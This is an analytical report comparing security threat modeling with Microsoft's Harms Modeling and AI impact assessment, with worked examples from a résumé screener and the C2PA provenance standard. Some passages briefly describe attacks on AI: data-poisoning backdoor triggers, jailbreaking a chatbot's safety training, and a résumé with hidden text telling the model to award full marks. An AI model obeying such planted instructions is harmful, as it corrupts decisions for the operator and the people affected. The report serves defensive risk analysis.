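# Harms modeling and responsible-AI impact assessment alongside security threat modeling

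## What security threat modeling covers and what it leaves out

Security threat modeling is a structured search, usually at design time, for the ways an adversary could compromise a system, followed by a choice of defenses. An adversary, or attacker, is someone who deliberately tries to make a system do what its owner forbids. Harms modeling is a structured search for the ways a technology could harm people or society, even without an adversary. The cause may be an accident, a design decision or an ordinary user with bad intentions. Harm here means a setback to a person's or group's safety, rights, opportunities or interests, or damage to society. An impact assessment is a related, documented review of a system's likely effects on people, which an organization writes before use and updates later, sometimes because the law requires it. Companies and governments apply these methods to AI systems,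 and the problems these organizations find depend a good deal on where they start looking.

### The four questions

Teams usually organize threat modeling around four questions. They ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

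Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building feels obliged to analyze the whole product, including parts it finished long ago and can no longer easily change. In answering the question about what to do, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, pass it to someone else or accept it. In Shostack's example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents, and the team may decide not to collect them after seeing what it would cost to protect them. The last question began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether anyone had filed the bugs, and grew to include whether the exercise was worth the time. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask only whether the job was "good enough". He thinks this version of the question suits beginners but takes attention away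 from the long term.

None of the four questions mentions an attacker. Shostack says they work for crossing a busy street, and answers to "What can go wrong?" can include people getting hurt. Teams narrow the focus when they settle on a scope and pick a tool. The Manifesto defines threat modeling as a search for security and privacy concerns, and STRIDE, the best-known threat modeling checklist, is narrower still.

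### Diagrams, assets and trust boundaries

Teams often draw a data-flow diagram to show what they are working on. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses the example of a fictional company, Fabrikam, which collects accounting files from its sales force, analyzes them on a database server and produces weekly reports. In the diagram, circles represent processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines represent data stores, arrows represent data flows, and rectangles represent the people and outside systems at the edges. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, the border between what the team trusts and what it does not. Fabrikam's server is inside the line and the salespeople's laptops are outside it.

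An asset is anything worth protecting. Fabrikam's assets include the sales figures, the list of sales staff and the server's ability to finish its calculations every week. The analyst then goes through the diagram piece by piece and asks whether someone could read or alter the files on their way to the server, whether an attacker could knock the server offline on the last day of a quarter, when an outage would do the most harm, and whether a salesperson could overwrite old figures to hide a suspicious sale and later deny it. The analyst spends more time on the flow that crosses the trust boundary than on the flow that stays within it.

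The prompts for this search come from STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six types of threat, each of which violates one security property. The definitions below follow Microsoft's current training page, *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*. The machine-learning examples come from a table in *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026).

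| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Machine-learning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records the private code users paste in |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without authorization | An attacker plants training examples that make the model misclassify anything carrying a hidden trigger |
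| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Someone switches off the logs, and nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing data to people with no right to it | An attacker queries a medical model repeatedly and reconstructs patient data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system unavailable to legitimate users | Specially built inputs use up as much energy and time as possible |
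| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining more access than the rules allow | A prompt gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training |

The last example is more of an analogy than the others, since the person who writes the prompt gains no new account or password. The others fit closely, and the method can be precise. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, applied it to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Under tampering, they found that an attacker could corrupt the training data by inserting false sensor readings or by flipping the labels on true ones. Hardware at the plant signs each reading, which blocks false readings. But the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signature doesn't prevent label flipping. An analyst who wrote only "data poisoning" on a list of risks could easily have missed that gap.

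### An adversary, an owner and a rule

Every row of the table needs someone hostile, an asset that belongs to somebody, and a rule to break.

Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random may not matter in ordinary use, but an attacker will set up the conditions that trigger it. That is a good reason to take rare flaws seriously, but it applies only when somebody wants to trigger them.

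Data are confidential when only the "people intended to access it" can do so, and they have integrity when "appropriate people" make the changes. In practice, whoever owns or runs the system decides who those people are. On its training page, Microsoft also tells analysts to rank threats partly by how a successful attack would affect the business. On that scale, harm to an outsider counts to the extent that it also harms the business.

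Machine learning had already challenged the rule by 2019. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack, seven of which it classes as violating no traditional notion of access or authorization. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. People corrupted it by sending it messages from ordinary accounts, as any other user could. If this was an attack, as the paper holds, then the rule must cover not only passwords and permissions but also what the owner wants the model to learn, do or keep secret.

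### Four routes to harm

Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted failures into intentional ones, where an adversary subverts the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This report needs four categories, because people can come to harm through an attack, a malfunction, use exactly as intended, or misuse. Misuse means harming someone with functions the system makes available, whether or not doing so breaks a security control.

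STRIDE handles attacks well, even when the victim is a bystander. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies it to software that detects pedestrians in images. An attacker can make the detector miss people by posing as the supplier of the images or the pretrained model (spoofing), or by altering either one (tampering). The pedestrian owns nothing in the system and never agreed to use it, but the analyst still finds the danger to her because it results from a violated security property.

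A pedestrian detector can also miss someone when there is no attacker, for example because engineers tested it only in dry daylight and it fails in snow. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this distributional shift, meaning that a system tested in one kind of environment cannot adapt to another. STRIDE has no category for this failure, since the images are genuine, nobody has tampered with the model and the software is running. A determined analyst could still make a category fit. Hernan and colleagues define availability to include performing acceptably, and Mauri and Damiani extend it to require that the model's learned distinctions be essentially correct. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, classifies data corrupted in transit as tampering even when the corruption is accidental. That makes sense for data in transit, because a code that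 reveals any change to a message detects both accidents and attacks, but such a code would not help a detector that fails in snow.

Security threat modeling is even less able to identify harms from a system used exactly as intended. Hernan and colleagues note that Fabrikam's insiders might want to see the list of salespeople if layoffs were coming, so they record a threat of information disclosure, but the threat model does not cover the layoffs themselves. Suppose Fabrikam trained a model on its weekly reports to choose whom to dismiss, and it ranked people who had spent part of the year on sick leave at the bottom. Those people would lose their jobs for having been ill, even though all six security properties would hold: the managers log in under their own names, the figures are accurate, the logs are complete, the data stay confidential, the server works, and everyone involved has permission.

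Security threat modeling catches some kinds of misuse and misses others. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) analyzed a smart speaker like the Amazon Echo, once with STRIDE and once with HARMS, a checklist they designed around domestic abuse. The five HARMS headings are harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. STRIDE identified eavesdropping through the microphones, altered logs that shift blame onto someone else, and hardware tampering such as disconnecting the mute button. But harassment matched none of STRIDE's six categories. An abusive partner can set alarms for the middle of the night, play loud music, flicker the lights or have the speaker read out cruel messages, all with a legitimate account and the product's ordinary functions.

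Some of the matches that Turk and colleagues find look generous. Whoever sets up the speaker controls the other accounts, and can give another adult a child's account with parental controls. Turk and colleagues pair such restrictions with denial of service, but an abuser who set up the device has the authority to assign accounts and so breaks none of the system's rules. They also say that gaslighting, or making someone doubt their own memory, fits none of the older frameworks well, yet their table pairs manipulation with tampering. They designed HARMS themselves, and made the comparison on paper for one type of device. It shows that the older frameworks have a gap, but not how often a working security team would miss harms because of it.

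Harms outside security can still involve a malicious person. In the speaker example, that person is in the house, and there is often no security violation at all. The phrase "harm without an adversary", which people sometimes use for everything outside security, is therefore misleading there, though it fits the detector in the snow and the layoffs at Fabrikam. An attack goes against what the owner wants from the system, whereas misuse is aimed at a person, and the owner may be the one doing it. A single act can be both, as when someone tricks a chatbot past its safety training to get help with stalking.

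The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places security within one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the agency's taxonomy of attacks. NIST uses the word "misuse" more narrowly. In a slide presentation, Vassilev defines it as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that an owner places on a generative AI system, a definition that does not cover the partner with the midnight alarms.

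### Attempts to widen the method

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat-modeling methods designed for AI on a small company's system, which uses language models to help read customers' e-mails and write market reports. They compared the output with security practitioners' list of ten language-model risks, nine of which applied to the system. All three methods found data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and exhaustion of computing resources. Two also found prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to override the model's instructions. None found misinformation or excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe). Seven of the company's developers read the results and gave every method its lowest marks for socio-technical threats.

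These gaps must come partly from incomplete catalogs, not only from the search for adversaries. The three methods also missed supply chain weaknesses and leaks of the model's hidden instructions, which any security team would consider its responsibility. The study covers one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which risks.

Some security specialists are extending threat modeling to close this gap. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* acknowledges that threat modeling has always concentrated on "motivated adversaries" and asks teams to add accidental misuse, such as relying on wrong answers. It counts users' safety and trust among the assets. It also argues that rare failures matter even without an attacker, because at global scale something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times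 a day. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* goes less far. It names overreliance as a challenge and recommends that systems signal their uncertainty, but it tells teams to map misuse scenarios "based on adversarial intent", so at that step they would not be looking for a well-meaning user who believes a wrong answer.

W3C adds the question "Who is affected?", which it takes from Microsoft's Harms Modeling, a method with its own harm categories and ratings. Teams are expected to consider people who never use the technology as well as those who do. The guide's worked example, a threat model of the Web, describes six groups of stakeholders. But the added question has so far had little effect on the threats listed. All ten are familiar security threats, such as impostor websites, network surveillance, stolen keys and broken cryptography.

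A team also can't always tell from the damage whether an attacker caused it. Biased output is usually considered a fairness problem, and Mauri and Damiani trace it to selection bias, where a data set, however large, contains too many similar cases to represent the population. Attackers can also cause it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz include injecting bias through outside data sources among their threats, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that a poisoned pretrained model can pass biased outputs on to the applications that use it. Checking where the data came from and who changed them may expose an attacker, but if nobody interfered, someone still has to check which people the data leave out.

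## Microsoft's Harms Modeling

In Microsoft's version of harms modeling, a product team lists the people its technology could affect, writes down how each might be harmed, and rates the harms to decide which to address first. The head of Microsoft's Ethics & Society, a group of designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists, introduced the method in the company's *Responsible innovation*, calling it the "ethical equivalent" of threat modeling and "more of an art than science".

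Harms Modeling and threat modeling both start from a description of the system, use a checklist to prompt ideas and end with a ranked list of problems to fix. In threat modeling, though, a tester can often check the properties behind STRIDE, for example by seeing whether a system accepts a forged signature, and analysts can use the trust boundaries on a diagram to decide where to look first. Harms Modeling has no equivalent of either, so its results depend a good deal on who takes part.

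### From purpose to harm statements

In Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, the team first defines the technology's purpose and use cases, then lists its stakeholders. Microsoft names four types: project sponsors, who pay for the system and make decisions about it; the people who build it; direct and indirect stakeholders, from users and bystanders to future generations; and marginalized populations, such as children, older adults and ethnic minorities. The types overlap, since an older user belongs to two of them, but they work well enough as reminders of whom to consider. Places, such as historic buildings and sacred sites, can also count as stakeholders.

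The team asks what customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them, then asks the same about everyone else. These questions come from value sensitive design, an approach in which designers find out what matters to the people a technology affects and take it into account from the start.

The team then writes harm statements using four sentence templates. The one for intended use states roughly that if people use a given feature for a given purpose, a given stakeholder could experience a given harm. The template for unintended use covers a user trying the feature for some other purpose, and the one for system error covers the feature failing while someone is relying on it. The misuse template covers a malicious actor using the feature to harm a stakeholder.

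These templates cover the cases that STRIDE missed. The pedestrian detector's failure in snow is a system error, and a model that ranks sick employees first for dismissal causes harm through its intended use. The misuse template requires a malicious person but not a broken security control, so it fits the partner who sets alarms for the middle of the night. Ordinary attacks have no separate template and would have to go under misuse.

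Microsoft says one person can do all this alone but prefers a group that includes developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers.

### Types of harm and their ratings

To help the team think of harms, Microsoft lists ten types in four families. The names below follow the rating sheet in Microsoft's *harms modeling*. Most of the examples come from a condensed copy of the full list that johnmaeda (2023) posted on GitHub, as part of a prompt for having a language model fill in the ratings. That copy repeats the economic-loss entries under dignity loss, apparently by mistake, so the dignity example comes from *List of Harms*, which adapts Microsoft's framework for machine learning.

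| Family | Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage | An automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair |
| | Emotional or psychological distress | Someone relies on a chatbot for mental health counseling |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss | A hiring system recommends fewer people with female names |
| | Economic loss | A lender charges higher rates in low-income areas |
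| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss | Labels laid over drone footage obscure the humanity of the people in it |
| | Liberty loss | An automated system sets a prison sentence that the prisoner cannot contest |
| | Privacy loss | Task-tracking software infers that an employee is having an affair |
| | Environmental impact | Mining for rare earths displaces the people who live nearby |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation | Synthetic speech sways an election |
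| | Social detriment | An image search for "CEO" reinforces a stereotype |

The team rates each type of harm on severity (how badly it would hurt someone), scale (how many people it would affect), probability (how likely it is) and frequency (how often it would happen to them), then rates its overall potential as low, moderate or high. The sheet has no formula for combining the four ratings, so two careful teams could easily reach different answers. Microsoft describes the result as a qualitative assessment that helps a team set priorities.

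The full list also mixes harms with their causes. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), of the AI incident database AIAAIC, object that Microsoft classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. This affects the severity ratings, because nobody can rate an inadequate fail-safe without knowing who gets hurt when it is needed. *List of Harms* avoids the problem by putting hazards and harms in separate columns. Microsoft's sentence templates also help, since each has slots for a stakeholder and what happens to them.

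### What remains of the method

In October 2024 Microsoft still had a toolkit page, also titled *Responsible innovation*, that described Harms Modeling and two companion practices. In Judgment Call, a card game, team members write product reviews from the point of view of different stakeholders. In Community Jury, a team discusses its product with people it would affect. By July 2025 Microsoft had removed both practices from the page and reduced the toolkit to a short passage in which it calls harms modeling an "informal framework". The passage keeps the four families and the comparison with security threat modeling, but has no stakeholder types, templates or ratings.

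Parts of the method remain in use elsewhere. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* has a section on potential harms and preliminary mitigations. C2PA, which sets a standard for recording where media come from, adapted Harms Modeling for its own review.

Microsoft now has a shorter list for its designers, *Types of AI harm*, with six categories: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, inappropriate or unsafe, and non-transparent output, plus overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output without checking it. A design that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails its review whatever its total score, which is a much firmer rule than anything in Harms Modeling. But the six categories concern the output a system gives its users and have no obvious place for a bystander's loss of privacy or a worker's loss of income.

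### A résumé-screening tool, analyzed twice

This example, including its ratings, is invented. An employer gets 20,000 job applications a year. Applicants upload a résumé to a website, a language model extracts their work history and gives them a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth. The vendor trained the model's scoring on ten years of the employer's hiring decisions. Résumés, scores and decisions go into an archive that every recruiter can search.

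The system faces at least one threat of each STRIDE type. Bots could apply under invented names (spoofing). An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the model to award 100 points (tampering). A recruiter could move a friend up the list and deny it later, because the system keeps no log of changes (repudiation). A thief could copy the archive (information disclosure). Someone could flood the website just before a deadline (denial of service). A flaw could give recruiters the administrator's power to change the scoring rules (elevation of privilege).

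A Harms Modeling pass might produce these statements:

| Template | Harm statement | Type | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | If recruiters use the score to make a shortlist, people who took time off for illness or children could lose interviews, because the employer rarely hired such people in the past | Opportunity loss | High | High | High | High | High |
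| Intended use | If the employer rejects people on the score alone, they could find no way to learn the reason or contest it | Liberty loss | Moderate | High | High | High | High |
| Unintended use | If a manager tries to use the score to set starting pay, new hires with unusual careers could earn less for the same work | Economic loss | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| System error | If the model scrambles a two-column résumé, the applicant could get a score near zero and lose an interview | Opportunity loss | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
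| Misuse | A recruiter could use the archive to find a former partner who had moved away to escape | Emotional or psychological distress | High | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Misuse | An applicant could use hidden text to push an honest applicant off the shortlist | Opportunity loss | High | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Misuse | A thief could use the archive to impersonate applicants | Privacy loss | High | High | Low | Low | Moderate |

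The hidden text and the stolen archive are on both lists, but with different victims. Under STRIDE, the hidden text harms the employer, whose scores are no longer reliable, while in the harms table it harms the honest applicant it displaces.

Only the STRIDE list includes the bots, the flooded website, the recruiter who covers for a friend and the permissions flaw. A longer harms session might have found some of them, since an applicant who can't reach the website loses a chance at the job.

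The other five harm statements, including all three rated high, have no match in STRIDE. When the tool marks someone down for a year of illness, it is accurately applying what it learned from the employer's past decisions. The recruiter looking for a former partner has permission to open the archive. A security analyst might well ask why every recruiter needs that permission, but only after considering that a recruiter could be a threat.

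Some of the fixes conflict. The employer needs to know which applicants are women or disabled to check whether the score disadvantages them, but the simplest protection against a stolen archive is not to collect that information. The employer could ask applicants to volunteer it and store it separately from their résumés so that recruiters can't see it. A log of every change would catch a recruiter who helps a friend, but it would also keep personal details that applicants may want deleted, so it should record decisions but not résumés.

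Giving reasons for rejection is harder, because an applicant who learns exactly what lowered her score can contest the decision, but the next applicant can use the same information to write a résumé that games the score. The fix for hidden text can also hurt people. Scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of searchable text, so a filter that rejects every file with invisible text would reject honest applicants. It would be safer to have the model read only what a recruiter sees on the page.

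### Impact, likelihood and scale

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on threat modeling for AI applications covers some of these harms. It says teams must treat overreliance, reinforcement of bias, loss of trust and persuasive but wrong answers as "first-class concerns", equal to technical and security failures. Microsoft attributes overreliance mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot. In the résumé tool, for example, recruiters might take a score of 31 as a verdict because the screen doesn't show that the model couldn't read the file. Microsoft also warns that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultures, and that these gaps matter even when nobody intends harm.

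Microsoft's guidance offers less help with finding such problems. It suggests three ways to begin: map where untrusted data enter the system, define what the system must never do, and plan how to detect and respond to failures at scale. A team could do all three for the résumé tool without considering applicants who had been ill.

More contentiously, Microsoft's guidance for very large systems is to prioritize harms by impact alone. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood, which can rank a terrible but very unlikely event below a mild and common one. Microsoft instead uses likelihood to shape the response. People can review rare, severe failures, while frequent ones need automated controls.

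Its argument rests on the failure that happens once in a million interactions. The expected number of failures is the number of interactions multiplied by the chance of failure in each one:

| System | Interactions | Expected failures at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé tool | 20,000 a year | One in 50 years |
| A mid-sized service | 1 million a day | One a day |
| A very large service | 1 billion a day | 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year |

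For the mid-sized service, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A product would need at least two billion interactions a day to reach Microsoft's figure of thousands of failures per day, and very few products have that many.

An average failure rate can also hide who is affected. Suppose a system fails in one interaction in a million, and every failure affects speakers of one language, who account for one interaction in a thousand. The failure rate for those speakers is one in a thousand, so one who uses the system ten times a day would encounter a failure about every three months.

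The arithmetic supports Microsoft's warning better than its remedy. A team that multiplies severity by the chance of failure in a single interaction leaves out the number of interactions. With that number included, the very large service has 1,000 severe failures a day, so severe failure there can't be called unlikely. Multiplication still works at scale as long as likelihood means the expected number of failures over some period.

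Microsoft also argues that a low likelihood gives teams "false comfort" and a reason to dismiss severe risks. This objection is stronger because the likelihood for a new AI system is often little more than a guess, and a team with a deadline has an incentive to guess low.

Ranking on impact alone ignores how many people get hurt. Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool handles 50 million applications a year. If one application in ten million leads to a recruiter tracking down a former partner, five people a year are affected. Scrambling one résumé in fifty would affect a million people, some of whom would lose a job they would otherwise have got. A ranking by impact puts the five people first however large the other group grows. It also gives the most serious risks the same rank, so it can't help a team prioritize among a dozen ways someone could die.

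Comparing harms by multiplication requires deciding how many lost jobs equal one person in danger, and there is no agreed number. That is a good reason to leave the gravest harms out of the calculation. A team could use the "never do" limits that Microsoft already recommends to rule out some of them, however rarely they would occur, and rank the rest by severity and the number of people they would hurt in a year. The Harms Modeling sheet suits this ranking better than the newer guidance does because it has columns for scale and frequency.

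### Whether structured exercises find more harms

Microsoft's method did not do well in the most direct test of it among recent experiments. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, asked 42 people at Google who write prompts for AI prototypes to list the possible harms of an e-mail summarizer. The participants then examined a toxicity classifier using one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer without help. The aids were Farsight, which shows news reports of related incidents and has a language model suggest use cases, stakeholders and harms; a simpler version of Farsight; and a document that combined Microsoft's Harms Modeling guide with an academic taxonomy of harms.

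Fourteen people used each aid. In the second unaided round, the Farsight group identified an average of 2.42 more harms per person than in the first, the group with the simpler version identified 3.00 more, and the group with the document identified 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the document was tiring to use.

The test was harsh because people worked alone, for at most 25 minutes, with a method that Microsoft recommends for groups. The document did change how some of them thought. Several followed its structure in the last round, and some paid more attention to under-represented groups.

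The quality of the extra harms is less clear. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored every harm for likelihood and severity, and the average scores didn't differ significantly between the aids. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The lower figure for severity weakens the case for ranking harms by impact on the grounds that likelihoods are guesswork.

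*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested groups instead, with 54 people in ten workshops. Six of the workshops were about a chatbot companion and used three methods, each once with an AI assistant and once without. In empathy mapping, the team chooses a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. In a futures wheel, the team starts with a trend and lists its consequences, then the consequences of those. The third method, free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas, served as the comparison.

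Free-form sessions on the chatbot produced 67 risks on average. Empathy mapping produced 78, and the raters scored them higher on every measure, including plausibility (4.03 against 3.72 out of 5) and severity (3.61 against 3.34). The futures wheel produced the most, 111, but their plausibility fell from 3.69 for immediate consequences to 3.32 for the most remote. With only two workshops per method, one talkative group could account for much of the difference. Still, the empathy mapping result supports the part of Harms Modeling in which a team considers one stakeholder at a time.

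The AI assistant's effect depended on the subject. For the chatbot, teams with the assistant found 96 risks on average, compared with 80 for teams without it, and raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. In the other four workshops, on a system for allocating donor kidneys, teams with the assistant averaged 46 risks and teams without it averaged 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity. The raters there worked in law or AI engineering, so they may have been poor judges of medical risks. Participants noticed that they became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short.

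These participants had all volunteered to think about harm, which many developers prefer not to do. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing a technology organization that had templates, workflows and training for this kind of work. Data scientists mostly ignored these resources. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a form, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

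Nahar and colleagues then asked 29 practitioners, most with no particular interest in responsible AI, to look for harms in their own projects using two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Everyone did the first task unaided. For the second, they read either ordinary examples of harm or vivid stories, all written by a language model. In one vivid story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the one employee who depends on it.

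| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent, first and second task | Harms found, first and second task | New categories of harm in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5, then 8.3 | 1.46, then 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Vivid | 5.4, then 16.6 | 1.31, then 2.31 | 1.38 |

The stories were of similar length, so reading time doesn't explain the difference. The vivid stories got people to do the exercise properly, which a better template probably wouldn't have done. Still, the gain was only about one harm per person, and dramatic stories could draw attention away from dull, common harms like a misread résumé.

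Language models can also produce the list of harms themselves. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) makes a grid with stakeholders down the side and types of AI failure across the top. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story, such as one in which "you" are a qualified applicant whom the hiring system rejects, and has crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 describe the harm that follows. Across five scenarios, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 came up with 4,113 harms. The workers and the model found similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so the combined list was more varied than either alone.

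Nine responsible-AI professionals who reviewed the results found stakeholders and harms they thought they would have missed. They also pointed out that someone would have to read all of the results, and they disagreed about whether a team should see such a list before or after thinking about the harms itself.

The newest tools are meant to make that reading easier to manage. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product against 2,034 past AI incidents and shows the few that seem most relevant. A language model rated its ranking above a generic one 86.2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking. In a separate study, 21 people who used the tool appeared to consider a wider range of risks and to rely more on evidence from incidents. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit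 to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026), 30 design professionals gave high ratings to a set of cards that pair values with harms, but they had only watched videos of the cards in use.

Together, the experiments show fairly well that examples and prompts lead people to write down more harms. It is much less clear whether those are the harms that matter, because no experiment compared a team's list with what later happened to the product's users.

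### Builders' imagination and the people affected

A longer list may not help if the people writing it have similar backgrounds. Several people in the Farsight study said the hardest part was imagining someone else's perspective. One realized they had been thinking from a very American point of view and hadn't considered that a government might use the toxicity classifier to monitor people's phones. Buçinca and colleagues make the same point about such teams, even when they are motivated. If nobody on the team for the résumé tool has ever had to explain a two-year gap in employment, the team might never add the statement about illness to the table.

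In the essay that introduced Harms Modeling, Microsoft acknowledged that however often a team exercises its moral imagination, "it's still our imagination". To address this limitation, it adapted citizens' juries into Community Jury. The jurors reflect the diversity of the community that a technology will serve. They meet the technology's designers, engineers and managers for at least an hour and a half, and preferably up to three hours. A neutral moderator runs the discussion, in which jurors hear from experts on the product, ask questions and work on solutions with the team.

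For the résumé tool, the jury should include people who have been out of work for a long time and people with disabilities who have applied for jobs. They could tell the team how applicants explain an employment gap, or what they do when a website can't read their file. They would be less likely to guess that the model had learned from ten years of past decisions to mark them down, so they would probably miss this problem unless the team had already noticed it and told them.

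A jury could also help when fixes conflict. For example, if applicants get detailed reasons for a rejection, some people will use them to game the score. Whether to give those reasons anyway depends partly on what applicants would tolerate, and the builders have no special knowledge of that. But Microsoft's format gives jurors no vote on the product, so the team can still ship the tool unchanged after listening to them for three hours.

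## The C2PA standard: a harms model beside a security threat model

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin to images, video, audio and documents. Its members examined the design using an adapted version of Microsoft's Harms Modeling and a security threat analysis. They published both analyses, so readers can compare what each method found in the same system.

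C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of police officers at a demonstration with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software writes a set of statements, called assertions, which might include the time, the place and the camera model. It also computes a hash of the picture, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the picture. It then signs all this with a secret key to produce a manifest, also called a Content Credential. If a newspaper crops the picture, its editing software adds a second manifest that refers to the first. A reader's software can check the hashes and signatures, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

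A picture can pass the check and still be misleading. In one of C2PA's examples, someone photographs a high-definition television, and the camera correctly signs a picture that viewers take for a real event.

### How C2PA assessed harms

C2PA's Threats and Harms Taskforce worked in three phases. First, it listed the standard's purposes, uses and stakeholders, including people who would never use it. It then adapted Microsoft's taxonomy and rated each harm. Finally, it looked for ways to reduce the harms through the specification, through guidance for toolmakers, or through non-technical action such as lobbying against abusive laws. The slides *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* (2022), by WITNESS, a human rights group and C2PA member, describe the work as aiming both to prevent harm and to promote critical uses of the standard.

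The taskforce combined Microsoft's method with human rights due diligence, in which an organization looks for ways its work could damage people's rights and acts to prevent that damage. It took its version of due diligence from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. C2PA gave freedom of expression and freedom of association their own headings and added a fifth rating to Microsoft's four, for disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups.

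C2PA also described three adoption scenarios. In the first, a few influential companies use the standard. In the second, people worldwide treat it as a credible reference, although many still can't or won't use it. The third, ongoing maintenance, continues through both. The taskforce rated harms only for the first scenario, but some would probably be worst when the standard is widely used, because a picture without a record looks more suspicious when most pictures have one.

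Members set the ratings internally, drawing on experts inside C2PA and earlier consultations by WITNESS. Before version 1.0, they also consulted outside groups, especially communities affected by similar technologies and often excluded by designers. C2PA does not report which entries or ratings those groups changed.

C2PA (2024) rates 34 potential harms in its current table. Four appear below, with the main mitigations from a companion table (C2PA, 2024).

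| Harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Impact on vulnerable groups | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of anonymity, as when an activist accidentally publishes her location | High | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high | High | Creators opt in and preview the record; the standard's own assertions exclude explicit personal data |
| Distrust of genuine pictures that have no record | High | High | High | High | High | Guidance on displaying records; efforts to make tools more widely available |
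| No way to contest an inaccurate result | High | High | High | High | High | A person checks uncertain matches; future guidance should consider appeals |
| Tools that leave out less common languages | High | High | High | Low to moderate | High | Toolmakers can translate assertions |

Seven of the 34 entries have the highest rating on all five scales, and all seven can occur without an attacker. Besides the two in this table, they include the exclusion of people with older devices, a two-tier system of trust that favors large news organizations, and overconfidence in the records.

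C2PA's mitigations for distrust are weak. It uses one set of measures for five kinds of misinformation, and most of these measures, such as protecting signing keys and checking who signed, address false records. Better key storage doesn't help a small newspaper whose genuine photograph has no record. The newspaper has to rely on C2PA's advice that viewers should not assume a picture without a Content Credential is untrustworthy.

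### What the security analysis protects

C2PA uses the word "asset" for a media file, but its security analysts set out to protect the provenance data attached to the file. They want software to detect any tampering with that data, and they want a way to limit the damage when an attacker removes it. C2PA does not guarantee that personal information will stay confidential, and refers readers to the harms documents on that subject.

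Small groups of experts built the analysis in live sessions and separate written work. They assumed attackers can read every public file and manifest, use signing software as ordinary customers, and publish to a large audience. Attackers don't start with anyone's secret keys but may try to steal them. The analysis excludes quantum attacks on the cryptography and attacks that depend on breaking another product's security.

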